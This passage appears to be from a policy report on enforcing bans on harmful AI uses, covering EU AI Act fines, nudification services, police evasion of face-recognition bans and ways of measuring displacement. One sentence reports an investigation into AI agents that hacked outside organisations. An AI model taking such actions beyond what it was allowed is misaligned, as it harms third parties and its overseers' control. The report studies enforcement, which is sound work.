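Companies that nudification services exploit can sue too. Meta's *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025) announced a lawsuit in Hong Kong against Joy Timeline, a company that had advertised such apps on Facebook and Instagram. Meta sought an order to keep the ads off its platforms and $289,200 in damages, partly to cover the cost of finding and removing the ads, according to Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025). No judgment appears to be public. Even a complete victory would not shut down the apps, because the order would cover only ads on Meta's platforms.

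### Who enforces the EU bans

The EU enforces its AI bans much as it enforces safety rules for products such as toys. Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which can demand documents, test a system and order its provider to change it or withdraw it from the market. The provider gets at most 15 working days to comply. If it doesn't, the authority can prohibit the system in its own country and must inform the European Commission and the other member states. They have 30 days to object if the case concerns a banned practice and three months otherwise. If nobody objects, the other countries must restrict the system as well.

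This procedure works better against a company with an office and customers in the EU than against an anonymous website, which may ignore the order. Enforcement also started unevenly, because several governments missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing their authorities. In 2025, the Commission proposed that its AI Office supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as xAI did with Grok.

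Authorities have been able to impose fines for banned practices since 2 August 2025, six months after the first bans took effect. Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the maximum is the lower of the two.

No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5, which contains the bans, by early December 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. That headline would be odd if a fine for a banned practice were already widely known. A national authority could still have imposed one without publicity, since the Act requires governments to report their fines to the Commission each year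 but does not require each fine to be announced publicly. The nudification ban had been in force for only a few days, too short a time for a case.

### Profit and the expected fine

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that a rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. On this view, breaking a ban pays if

profit > p × F

where p is the probability of punishment and F is the size of the penalty.

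A nudification service with an annual turnover of €2 million counts as a small company, so its maximum fine is 7% of turnover, or €140,000. If it has a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the expected fine is at most €14,000. If a quarter of its turnover, €500,000, is profit, the owner would treat that fine as a minor business expense.

Catching more offenders would not solve this. Even if every illegal service received the maximum fine every year, this one would keep €360,000 a year. Any small company whose profit exceeds 7% of its turnover would also still make money after the fine. If the authority took three years to act and imposed a single fine, it could take at most €140,000 of the service's €1.5 million in profit.

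The table compares this service with three other cases. The last is a technology company with a turnover of €10 billion, whose image generator earns an extra €20 million a year because it lacks proper safeguards. All the profit figures are invented.

| Case | Profit from breaking the ban | Cost if punished | Expected cost at a one-in-ten chance | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
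| Small service, maximum fine | €500,000 | €140,000 | €14,000 | Impossible: certainty is not enough |
| Small service, maximum fine and permanent closure, losing three more years of profit | €500,000 | €1.64 million | €164,000 | About 31% |
| Small service, if the €35 million maximum applied | €500,000 | €35 million | €3.5 million | About 1.4% |
| Large company, maximum fine | €20 million | €700 million | €70 million | About 3% |

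Fines are much better suited to a large company than to a nudification service. Authorities calculate the company's maximum fine from its total sales, and the banned feature brings in only a tiny part of those. The company also has offices and bank accounts that a court can reach. A nudification service makes most or all of its money from the banned activity, so a fine of 7% of turnover is small compared with what it gains.

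Legislators set the lower limit because a €35 million fine for an honest mistake would destroy a start-up, but the limit also protects small companies whose whole business is illegal. An exception for deliberate violations would allow larger fines, but a company with €500,000 in the bank can't pay €35 million, and its owner can dissolve it and start another. The UK's online safety law has no lower limit for small companies. Its maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but Ofcom fined Itai Tech only £50,000 for its missing age checks.

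Closure changes the calculation more than the fine does, as the second row shows, but only if the owner can't quickly reopen the service under another name. Criminal law can do more, because an owner can't escape a prison sentence by dissolving the company. The UK's supply offence allows for prison, but police first have to find the owner in a country that will extradite them.

These sums assume that owners know the odds and care only about money. Some sites closed after San Francisco sued, which suggests that some owners may overestimate the danger. Others can afford to take the risk. One service in ISD's survey claims to have paid over $2.6 million in referral commissions, at rates of up to 40%. If so, the referred customers spent at least $6.5 million. Even if they had spent it all in one year, 7% of it would be $455,000, less than a fifth of the commissions.

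### Fines that go unpaid

A fine deters even less if the offender doesn't expect to pay it. If authorities collected only half their fines, the expected cost to the small service in the first row would fall from €14,000 to €7,000.

Between April 2025 and June 2026, Ofcom imposed £6.1 million in penalties under the online safety law on nine companies that were based abroad or did not say where they were based. When asked how much it had received, Ofcom replied that the law prevented it from saying (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026). City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’* reports that Ofcom had at one point fined technology companies nearly £3 million, much of which remained unpaid.

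4chan is an American message board where users also request and share fake nudes. Ofcom first fined it £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, and its lawyer told the BBC that the site had no intention of paying. In March 2026, the regulator fined it another £520,000, mostly for missing age checks (Ofcom, *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*, 2026). A larger fine is unlikely to make a company comply if it has already refused to pay a small one.

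Ofcom has no such difficulty collecting fines from most of the companies it regulates. Across all its sectors, it issued £47.2 million in penalties in the year to March 2026 and collected £47.1 million, though some of that money may have come from earlier fines, according to the *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026). The total was unusually high mainly because of a fine on Virgin Media, a telecoms company whose network and customers are in the UK.

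European regulators have had a similar experience with Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs from the internet and sells police a search engine for faces. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for breaking data protection law. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was complying, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These penalties total €95.7 million.

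There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. The company argues that EU data protection law doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, saying the company had ignored the regulators. The Dutch authority had already said it was considering whether it could hold the directors personally responsible. In the UK, where Clearview did appeal, a tribunal cancelled a £7.5 million fine in 2023 because it found that the regulator lacked jurisdiction. A higher tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back.

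Scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database has also been banned under the AI Act since February 2025. The new ban does not make it easier to collect money from a company with no assets in Europe, and the maximum fine may be lower. If Clearview counts as a small or medium-sized company with turnover of up to €50 million, the AI Act caps its fine at €3.5 million. But the fines may still discourage European police forces and companies from buying its product, since they can't ignore their own regulators.

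### Cutting off a service's suppliers

If officials can't enforce a ban against a service's owner, they can turn to the companies the service depends on. Ofcom says it can ask a court to make payment companies or advertisers withdraw from a site that breaks the online safety law, or to make internet providers block it in the UK. EU product law gives market surveillance authorities a similar last resort against serious risks. They can demand that online material about a product be removed and, if that fails, require other companies to restrict access to the site.

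Nudification sites depend on a small number of technical suppliers. ISD found that 104 of the 181 sites it examined used Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attacks, and 28 used Vercel, a hosting company. Sixty-five had registered their web addresses through Namecheap. In Indicator's smaller sample of ten sites, five used Cloudflare and six let visitors log in with a Google account.

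These companies serve millions of lawful websites, and ISD does not suggest that they knew what these customers were doing. They would know after a formal notice from a regulator, and a UK host that then left a nudification tool online could be liable under the supply offence. Some domain registrars and registries voluntarily helped San Francisco take sites down.

A site can get around this method by changing suppliers, for example by moving from Cloudflare to a competitor. Most of these sites use software that lets an owner quickly set up a copy elsewhere, so ISD recommends that suppliers coordinate their action.

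Payment companies look like an even better target, since few owners would run a site that made no money. ISD found references to Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 27 and PayPal on 20, but did not confirm that any of these companies handled payments. It followed the payment process on 28 sites and found card payments that went through cryptocurrency companies. In these payments, the customer sees a familiar card form, the site receives cryptocurrency, and the bank may never learn what the customer bought.

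At least four of the 28 sites also took Telegram's in-app currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. One site recruited people to accept customers' payments through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Revolut, and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Banks and card companies can make paying less convenient and drive away casual customers, but they can't cut off the money completely.

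Officials can also make the sites harder to find. The table shows how people reached the ten busiest sites on ISD's list between December 2025 and February 2026.

| Route to the site | Share of 161 million visits | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct visits | 52.5% | Hosts, domain registrars and internet providers |
| Unpaid search results | 25% | Search engines |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% | The owners of those websites, and search engines that rank them |
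| Social media | 3.6% | Platforms, above all YouTube and X |
| Display advertisements | 2.7% | Advertising companies |

Search engines are the most promising target after hosts and registrars, because they account for a quarter of visits and lead people to many of the articles that recommend these tools. Targeting them would have less effect on direct visits, which include those from people who type in an address or use a bookmark. Social media may lead to more visits than are attributed to it, since someone who first hears of a site on YouTube may later visit it directly.

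Platforms' own rules have not kept out advertisements for nudification apps. When Meta announced its lawsuit in June 2025, it said it removed these advertisements, blocked links to the apps' websites and restricted search terms such as "undress". Yet Indicator found at least 9,156 such advertisements on Facebook and Instagram from 10 September, bringing its count for 2025 to more than 25,000. Meta earns money from each advertisement until it takes the advertisement down, so a regulator has reason to check whether the advertisements still appear instead of relying on Meta's policy.

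In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported more than 100 nudification apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, and each company removed over two dozen. For *Dangerous by Design*, the group then searched both stores for seven terms, including "nudify", "deepfake" and "face swap", and tested the top ten results for each. It found that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could show a woman naked or barely clothed. Both stores had run advertisements for such apps and suggested search terms that led to more of them. After the group and Bloomberg News shared the results, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

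The group also reports that the nudification apps in its searches had 483 million downloads. Many of these apps are general photo editors or face-swap apps, so most of the downloads may have been unrelated to nudity.

ISD still found nudification apps easily in both stores in March 2026, but none appeared when it repeated the searches in June. This is the clearest sign that an intermediary can make a banned product harder to get, and the stores needed no court order. It isn't clear how far they were responding to bad publicity or to the UK's supply offence, which was about to take effect. The improvement may also be limited, because people can misuse ordinary photo editors and face-swap apps in the same way, and ISD warns that keyword searches may not be enough to identify such apps.

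The company that supplies the AI model can also help stop banned services. The Tech Transparency Project tested an app that sent users' photographs to xAI's Grok. The app returned a topless picture, even though Grok's own app refused such requests. The developer said he had not known that Grok could do this, and tightened his settings. If xAI had applied the same filter to business customers as to its own users, it could have prevented the problem in every app that used its model.

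None of these companies can stop a person from running an open-weight model on their own computer. ISD found 4chan users sharing step-by-step guides to software that makes fake nudes without a website, an app store or a payment.

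## Enforcing bans on uses the public cannot see

Nudification sites have to be open to strangers, but police can use face recognition without anyone outside the department knowing. An officer needs only a photograph and access to the right software to identify someone. This makes bans on police face recognition hard to enforce. By May 2024, 21 American cities and counties, as well as Vermont, had passed such bans, according to a trade group's count cited in The Washington Post (MacMillan, 2024).

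In a typical search, an officer uploads a still from a security camera. Facial recognition software compares it with a database of mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures from the internet, and returns a list of similar faces. The officer picks a likely match and looks for other evidence, such as a witness or a tattoo. Police can then cite that evidence in their report as the reason for the arrest and leave out the search.

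A face recognition search may not come up in court. Police and prosecutors treat a match as a lead rather than proof, so in most places they don't have to tell the defendant about it. Miami police who had identified protesters with face recognition wrote only that they had used "investigative means". The defence lawyers learned about the face recognition from television reporters, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*. Suspects are the people most likely to object to a search, but they usually don't know one took place.

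### Breaches and loopholes

The Markup, a publication that investigates technology, reviewed 17 local face recognition bans in 2021. In six of the cities, officials said police could still get results from other organizations. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and technology that other government bodies run. Councillor Ricky Burgess voted for it but called it "window dressing", because the city's police could still use the state's system. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, said they could use results from businesses. Officers who do these things are obeying the law as their cities understand it, so better detection would not stop them unless the council also rewrote the ban.

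Two San Francisco police officers broke the city's facial recognition ban in 2020 and 2021 by asking other agencies to run at least five searches for suspects in robberies, stabbings and an assault. None of the searches produced a match. A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them, but the city did not penalise the department. The searches became public because the ordinance requires the police to report each year on their use of surveillance technology, and Secure Justice, a group that monitors police surveillance, gave the report to MacMillan's newspaper.

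Austin's police received the results of at least 13 face recognition searches from police in the nearby suburb of Leander between May 2022 and January 2024. Austin detectives had explicitly asked for at least six of them, and Leander sent results in at least seven other cases without any clear request. Austin's council had foreseen this and banned the use of "information obtained" from face recognition as well as the technology itself, with an exception for emergencies that the city manager approves. A police spokeswoman said that nobody had authorised the searches and that the department would review them. MacMillan found the searches through public records requests and confidential sources.

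These totals are minimums, and a department may be able to get a search without asking for one. In 2020, San Francisco police circulated a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which serves many police forces, ran the photograph through its software and sent back a name. The police said they had not requested the search and had already recognised the man. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, says officers commonly used such bulletins to get matches they could deny having asked for. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

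| City | What police did or said they could do | Status under the city's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Use face recognition through the state | Allowed by the wording |
| Madison | Use results from businesses | Allowed, according to the police |
| Northampton, Massachusetts | Use results from businesses and other agencies | Disputed: the police chief said yes, a civil liberties lawyer said no |
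| San Francisco | Asked other agencies for at least five searches | Breach, as the department acknowledged |
| San Francisco | Received a match after circulating a photograph | Disputed: city officials said the ban ruled out using the match, and police said they had not needed it |
| Austin | Received the results of at least 13 searches | Apparent breach, unless the city manager approved an emergency |

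### New Orleans and the private camera network

New Orleans officials denied for years that the city's police used face recognition. In autumn 2020 the city answered a records request by saying that the department "does not employ" such software. Soon afterwards The Lens, a local news site, revealed that the state police and the FBI had been running searches for the city's detectives. The police superintendent said he hadn't known. The council banned the technology that December by six votes to one, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*.

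In July 2022 the council voted four to two to lift the ban. Under the new rule, police could request a face recognition search to investigate a violent crime or find a missing person, but only after exhausting other methods and with a supervisor's approval. A state centre ran the search and returned a match only if at least two trained examiners agreed. The rule forbade using face recognition for general surveillance. A second ordinance, in August, required the police to report their searches to the council.

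The official system produced few useful results. Verite News (2023) reports that the police had 13 searches run from October 2022 to July 2023. These gave five possible identities, two of which were "bad matches", and led to no arrests of anyone the software had matched. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that a 2023 federal audit found 19 requests and one useful match, and that investigators complained about the delay.

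Officers had a faster alternative. Project NOLA, a non-profit founded by former policeman Bryan Lagarde, runs about 5,000 cameras in the city, mostly on private buildings. In early 2023 it began adding cameras that compare every passing face with a watch list. When the software found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The police had no contract with Project NOLA and did not control the list.

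New Orleans police secretly used facial recognition cameras for two years before The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) exposed the practice. The newspaper linked the cameras to dozens of arrests, including at least four of people charged only with nonviolent crimes. The police included none of these cases in their mandatory reports to the city council, and most of the detailed arrest records did not mention facial recognition.

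Anne Kirkpatrick, by then the police superintendent, paused the alerts in early April 2025, after a captain raised concerns and about two months after the Post began requesting records. The city's district attorney, Jason Williams, defended the arrangement, comparing a call from Lagarde to one from a neighbour who sees a crime through her window.

The comparison has some legal basis, because the 2022 rule let police accept face recognition evidence that others volunteered and request it for a specific investigation. But Project NOLA, unlike a neighbour, scanned every passer-by for two years on behalf of the police. Detectives also went to Lagarde themselves. One sent him pictures of a man who had snatched a phone. Project NOLA identified a suspect and added him to its watch list, and its cameras found him a few days later.

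The pause stopped the app's alerts, but Project NOLA's staff kept passing suspects' locations to the police by phone, text and email. In December 2025 Lagarde was still sending what he called "unsolicited" tips, according to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*. French's *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) reported that state police and several federal agencies kept receiving automatic alerts.

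The council considered an ordinance that would have legalized live face recognition for 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching, and required regular reports on matches, arrests and accuracy. Opponents warned that a new state law could force the city to share the data with immigration authorities regardless of the ordinance. The council postponed its vote and never passed the measure.

In April 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published evidence that the police had not stopped. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, had obtained emails showing that officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA to locate suspects in November 2025, seven months after the pause. The department dismissed his complaint, saying that a request was not a "use" of face recognition. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, presumes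 that the practice continues. That is plausible, since Wollenweber says the department never ordered officers to stop, but he has received no records from after November.

### The police case and the retreat from bans

Like New Orleans, Virginia and California changed course. Virginia ended its ban on local police use in July 2022, a year after approving it, and California let a temporary ban expire at the end of that year. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) attributes the trend to rising crime and to lobbying by the technology's developers. San Francisco kept its ban, but in March 2024 its voters gave the police more freedom to use cameras and drones.

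When the New Orleans police asked for the repeal, they cited a 67% rise in homicides over two years, compared with the previous two. This is weak evidence against the ban, because part of the rise came before the ban took effect at the end of 2020, and violence was increasing in most large American cities at the time. By May 2025 violent crime was at a historic low in New Orleans, as it was in much of the country, so that drop can't be credited to face recognition either. The ACLU of Louisiana said that the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted they had no evidence that the technology would reduce violence.

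The police have a stronger argument in individual cases. An Austin officer who received a set of photographs from Leander replied "That's him!", and prosecutors charged the man with aggravated assault. Project NOLA claims its face recognition cameras contributed to at least 34 arrests, and its alerts helped recapture some of the ten men who escaped from a New Orleans jail in May 2025. Mike Sena, who runs the Northern California centre, said he would not "just sit on" a possible lead to a murder suspect. The poor results of New Orleans' official system don't refute this, because the checks that protected people from false matches also slowed the searches.

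Civil liberties groups reply that arresting the wrong person is not a success. By 2025, journalists had found at least eight Americans whom police wrongly arrested because of face recognition. One was Randal Reid, a Black man from Georgia who spent about a week in jail over the theft of luxury purses near New Orleans. He had never been to Louisiana, according to the ACLU (2025). Federal researchers have found the technology less accurate for people of colour, and all 15 of New Orleans officers' requests in the first nine months concerned Black people. Defendants can't challenge a search they don't know about. Live scanning may also deter protest, as EU legislators feared.

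Neither side knows how many cases police would have failed to solve without a match, or how many matches were wrong. The count of 34 arrests for Project NOLA comes from its own Facebook posts, and nobody has published a full list. Virginia came closer to an answer by requiring departments to publish their use. No department reported any use in 2023 or 2024, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). If that is accurate, local police had lost very little under the ban. But such reports can be incomplete, as New Orleans's were when they omitted the live alerts.

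### Making hidden use enforceable

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compared the wording of 17 local face recognition bans and identified what makes them enforceable. It considers it essential to ban results from other agencies, since officers can otherwise ask a neighbouring force to run the search. Berkeley forbids city staff to "obtain, retain, request, access, or use" face recognition or any information from it, whatever the source. The word "request" would have defeated the New Orleans police's argument that asking Project NOLA for help was not a use.

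Such a clause binds only the city's own staff. It can't stop a regional centre from running a photograph through face recognition or a federal agency from offering its tools. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, June 2026) describes a federal plan to give local police the software that immigration agents use. Officers in a city with a ban may soon have face recognition on their own phones and not need to ask a colleague in the suburbs to run a search.

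Logs give an investigator something to check. Berkeley staff who receive a match by accident must generally delete it and record what happened, and the city includes those records in an annual report. A stricter rule would require officers to log every result from outside, with its source and the case number. This would add little burden, as Lagarde says he already asks police for a case number with each request. Such logs matter most when the supplier is private. Project NOLA, for example, is not subject to public records law, and Wollenweber got its emails only because the police had copies.

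Public reporting has a mixed record. It exposed San Francisco's five searches, but in New Orleans it misled the council for two years because the police decided what to include. An auditor could catch omissions by comparing a department's reports with officers' emails and the records of agencies that run searches for them. Councils can also weaken reporting duties with little public attention. In July 2026, San Francisco's supervisors passed a 362-page revision of the city's codes by seven votes to four, despite concerns about its changes to surveillance reporting, according to Mission Local (2026).

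Minneapolis excludes evidence that police collect in violation of its facial recognition ban. This gives officers a reason to obey even if nobody disciplines them, since an illegal search could ruin their case. But police seldom present the match in court, so exclusion is a weak deterrent unless it also covers the evidence the match led to and prosecutors have to tell the defence about every search.

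Residents can also enforce a ban by suing. In Oakland, any person may sue over any violation. EFF prefers this to allowing suits only by people whom police have searched, because those people are hard to identify. San Francisco's law is narrower, because someone who discovers a violation must notify the city and can sue only if the city fails to correct it within 30 days. It isn't clear how a department would correct a search it has already run. Residents who win can recover their lawyers' fees, since few could afford to sue otherwise.

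Secure Justice used this right in 2024. Its lawsuit alleges that San Francisco's police broke the face recognition ban by outsourcing searches and also broke other parts of the surveillance law, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF’s law that controls police surveillance* (2025). The case was still in progress in July 2026.

In September 2025 a city supervisor, Matt Dorsey, proposed to repeal the provision on lawyers' fees. The Voice of San Francisco reported that he said it encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits" that had already wasted hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also accused Secure Justice's director, who had helped to write the law, of profiting from it. Civil liberties groups had lost an earlier case about police use of private cameras, but a city that wants to discourage weak cases could limit the fees rather than repeal the provision. The district attorney works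 with the police and the city attorney represents them, so neither is well placed to sue the police.

A right to sue is of little use to people who never learn of a violation, so it depends on the logs and reports. Protections for staff who report misconduct, such as Berkeley's, also help. Confidential sources supplied some of the documents that exposed the searches in Austin.

### Emotion recognition at work

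The EU's ban on inferring workers' emotions raises a similar problem. Call centres usually record their calls anyway, and software can score the recordings for anger or boredom without the staff noticing. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers tracking employees' emotions but not customers'. This makes violations even harder to detect, because both voices are on the same call. An inspector who finds the software would have to check which voice it analyses, what scores it stores and whether managers can see them.

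Regulators have some advantages that American cities lack. The ban covers employers and also suppliers, which have to advertise to find customers. Many people inside a company may see the scores, including supervisors, technicians and union representatives. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a market surveillance authority without showing that it affected them personally. The authority can then use its inspection powers, whereas a resident of San Francisco would have to sue.

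## Predicting and measuring displacement

Shutting down a banned service does little good if its users carry on elsewhere. Criminologists have studied this problem since at least the 1970s, mostly by checking whether better locks, lighting or patrols in one place drive offenders to another. AI regulators can use their methods, but not all of their findings apply to AI.

### The forms of displacement

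Guerette's guide for American police, *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (2009), describes five things offenders may change: place, time, target, method or type of offence. A new offender may also take over from one who has stopped. Guerette calls this replacement rather than displacement because nobody has moved. A regulator should still count it, since the victims are no better off.

The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which a measure also reduces harmful activity beyond the places or methods it targeted. For example, cameras in one car park can also reduce thefts in the next.

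Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, looked for both effects in 102 evaluations of projects that had made crime harder, riskier or less rewarding in a particular setting. The evaluations contained 574 separate checks, of which 26% found signs of displacement and 27% found signs of diffusion. The table gives the results for each form, with an example of how it might appear after an AI ban.

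| What changes | Example after an AI ban | Checks that found displacement | Checks that found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Users move to a nudification site run from a country without a ban | 23% | 37% |
| Time | Police search recorded footage the next day instead of scanning faces live | 36% | 16% |
| Target | A user whose tool blocks celebrities' faces uploads a classmate's | 33% | 24% |
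| Method | A user runs an open-weight model at home | 22% | 12% |
| Offence | A harasser who can't make a fake nude publishes the victim's address | 26% | 16% |
| Offender | A new owner opens a site after a court closes a competitor's | Not counted | Not counted |

The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of crime that moved, so a regulator can't use it as a displacement rate. Only 13 of the evaluations allowed a comparison between the crime that moved nearby and the crime prevented, and in those the amount that moved tended to be smaller. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), a later review of police operations in small areas, also concluded that diffusion was more likely than displacement.

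Many of the 102 evaluations were too poorly designed to support a confident answer about displacement, and a few gave no data for what they reported, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. Offenders may also have moved to places or crimes that the evaluations didn't check, such as another police district or internet fraud. Nearly half of the checks were for movement to another place, and only 49 were for a change of method, which may be the most important form of displacement for AI tools. The review is good evidence that displacement is not inevitable, but it gives little basis for estimating how much a ban on software would cause.

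### Why some users stop

Moving takes effort, and many offenders don't think the reward is worth it. Guerette gives the example of a casual shoplifter whose local supermarket has improved its security. The shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket to steal the odd item. Offenders also prefer places and methods they already know, so those who do move tend not to go far.

Committed offenders are harder to stop because people who steal to pay for drugs, or who make a living from crime, have more reason to look for new opportunities and learn new skills. By contrast, after police and street closures disrupted a prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved to other areas. Many had sold sex only because it was an easy way to make money, and gave it up when it became harder and riskier.

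By the same reasoning, a teenager who tried a nudification app after seeing an advertisement may not bother to install an image model, but someone who already trades fake nudes on a message board probably will. The owner of a profitable site has the strongest reason to start again.

Diffusion can happen because offenders don't know how far a measure reaches and avoid more than they need to, or because they decide that the remaining opportunities are too much trouble. An AI ban could cause diffusion in both ways. A company that sells a photo editor might tighten its filters because it isn't sure whether the law covers its product, and a user who finds three dead links might give up.

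Criminologists call displacement benign if offenders turn to something less serious, as when a user moves from realistic fake nudes to cartoons of invented people. They call it malign if offenders turn to something worse, such as a service that also accepts photographs of children.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, proposed a standard measure, the weighted displacement quotient. It compares the change in the places where activity might have gone with the change in the place where the measure applied:

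quotient = (Dₐ/Cₐ − D_b/C_b) / (Rₐ/Cₐ − R_b/C_b)

For an AI ban, R is activity at the banned service, D is activity at nearby services users might move to, and C is activity in a comparison group that the ban doesn't affect. b and a stand for before and after the ban. Dividing by C accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as growing interest in AI.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
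|---|---|---|
| Banned service (R) | 100 | 60 |
| Nearby services (D) | 50 | 62 |
| Comparison group (C) | 200 | 200 |

With these invented figures, the quotient is (0.31 − 0.25) / (0.30 − 0.50) = −0.3. The banned service lost 40 units of activity and nearby services gained 12, so 30% of the lost activity moved and the ban prevented 28 units overall. A quotient of zero means that none of the lost activity moved, and −1 means that all of it did. A positive quotient indicates diffusion. The absolute value of a negative quotient estimates the displacement rate d, which is one factor in choosing between a ban and a restriction.

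The estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose that group's activity had risen from 200 to 220. Without a ban, the banned service would then probably have grown to 110 and the nearby services to 55. The ban would therefore have removed 50 units, of which only 7 moved, giving a quotient of −0.14. The estimated displacement is less than half as large as before, even though the counts for the banned and nearby services are the same.

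Guerette works through a case from Lancashire, England, where police and other agencies tackled disorder in a poor neighbourhood. Crimes there fell from 207 to 110. In the surrounding area they fell from 178 to 157, while in a comparison area they rose from 308 to 318. The guide prints a quotient of 0.411, but these figures give 0.26. Both values indicate that the benefit spread to the surrounding area. Using 0.26, the project prevented about 26 crimes nearby for every 100 it prevented in the neighbourhood, and about 131 crimes overall.

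The quotient is unreliable when a ban has little effect on the activity it targets. If activity at the banned service fell only from 100 units to 98, a chance rise of two units elsewhere would look like total displacement. Guerette advises against looking for displacement unless the measure has reduced the activity it targeted.

### What to measure before a ban starts

A regulator needs pre-ban data on the banned service, the alternatives users are likely to move to, and the comparison group. It may be able to buy old website traffic data later, but it can't go back and survey users about what they were doing at the time. It should also record harm, for example through victims' reports, as well as website visits. Data collection should begin before the government announces the ban, since some users will move early.

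Guerette sets three conditions for choosing which destinations to watch. There must be a reason to expect people to go there, nothing else should be affecting activity there at the same time, and the destination should be a suitable size. The 12 displaced units in the example are obvious among nearby services that started with 50, but would be undetectable among general-purpose chatbots that started with 20,000.

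The comparison group could be a similar country or state without a ban. This works badly if the provider responds to the ban by changing its product worldwide, because the ban then affects the comparison group too.

Hidden destinations are the most serious problem. If another 10 units in the example had moved to software on people's own computers, where nobody counted them, the true displacement rate would be 22 out of 40, or 55%, but the calculated rate would still be 30%. Missing a destination makes displacement look smaller and the ban look more successful.

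American age-verification laws show how large this error can be. Since 2023, twenty-five states have required pornography websites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, blocked everyone in most of these states, while some of its biggest competitors ignored the law. Brown, Davis and Pope (*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, 2026) followed a changing panel of about 550,000 internet users whose devices recorded the sites they visited. They compared users in states where Pornhub had withdrawn with users in states where it was still available.

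Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 leading sites, about 50 were at sites that never complied. Another 30 continued at the complying sites through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else. Ten moved to noncomplying sites, and ten stopped.

Most traffic data locate users by their internet address. An analyst with such data would see all 50 hours disappear from the complying sites and ten reappear at others, and would calculate a displacement rate of 20%. The true rate was 80%, counting VPN use as a change of method. VPN users might also appear as extra visitors in a comparison state, which would distort the estimate further.

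Brown and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew where each panel member lived. They inferred VPN use from the time people in blocked states still spent on complying sites, though a little of that time may have been spent reading the closure notice. The panel also excluded minors, whom the laws were meant to protect, and missed private browsing. But it covered more than 200,000 smaller pornography sites, and the researchers found no meaningful movement to them.

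### Blocking one piracy site or many

UK courts have repeatedly ordered internet providers to block websites that offer pirated films and television, which allows an unusually direct test of whether it is better to act against one service or many. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied the blocking of one dominant site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. Each time, they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all, over the three months before and the three months after. If the blocks changed behaviour, the heavy users' behaviour should have changed more.

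Blocking The Pirate Bay alone didn't produce a lasting increase in the use of paid streaming services. Its users turned to other piracy sites and VPNs. Later blocks increased the use of paid services among people who had visited the blocked sites, by about 8% in 2013 and 7% to 12% in 2014.

Visits to unblocked piracy sites also fell in 2014, which is a diffusion of benefits. The size of this effect is uncertain because heavy users' visits to those sites were already declining slightly before the blocks. Before the 2013 blocks, by contrast, heavy users were increasingly visiting unblocked torrent sites, which help people share files with one another. Danaher and colleagues suggest that some users may have heard about the court case the month before. If so, a baseline from those weeks already included some displacement.

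They also tested whether the larger blocks succeeded because users became afraid of enforcement or because piracy became more trouble, since users had to find and learn to use unfamiliar sites. Many of the blocked sites listed links to files stored online in cyberlockers. In 2013, visits to unblocked cyberlockers fell but visits to unblocked torrent sites did not. Fear should have reduced both, so the extra trouble is the better explanation.

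The 2012 figures also show how much estimates of displacement depend on the unit of measurement. Among the heaviest users, average monthly visits to The Pirate Bay fell by about 220, while visits to other torrent sites rose by only about 22. The share of piracy that moved could be more than a tenth, because someone can download many films in a single visit.

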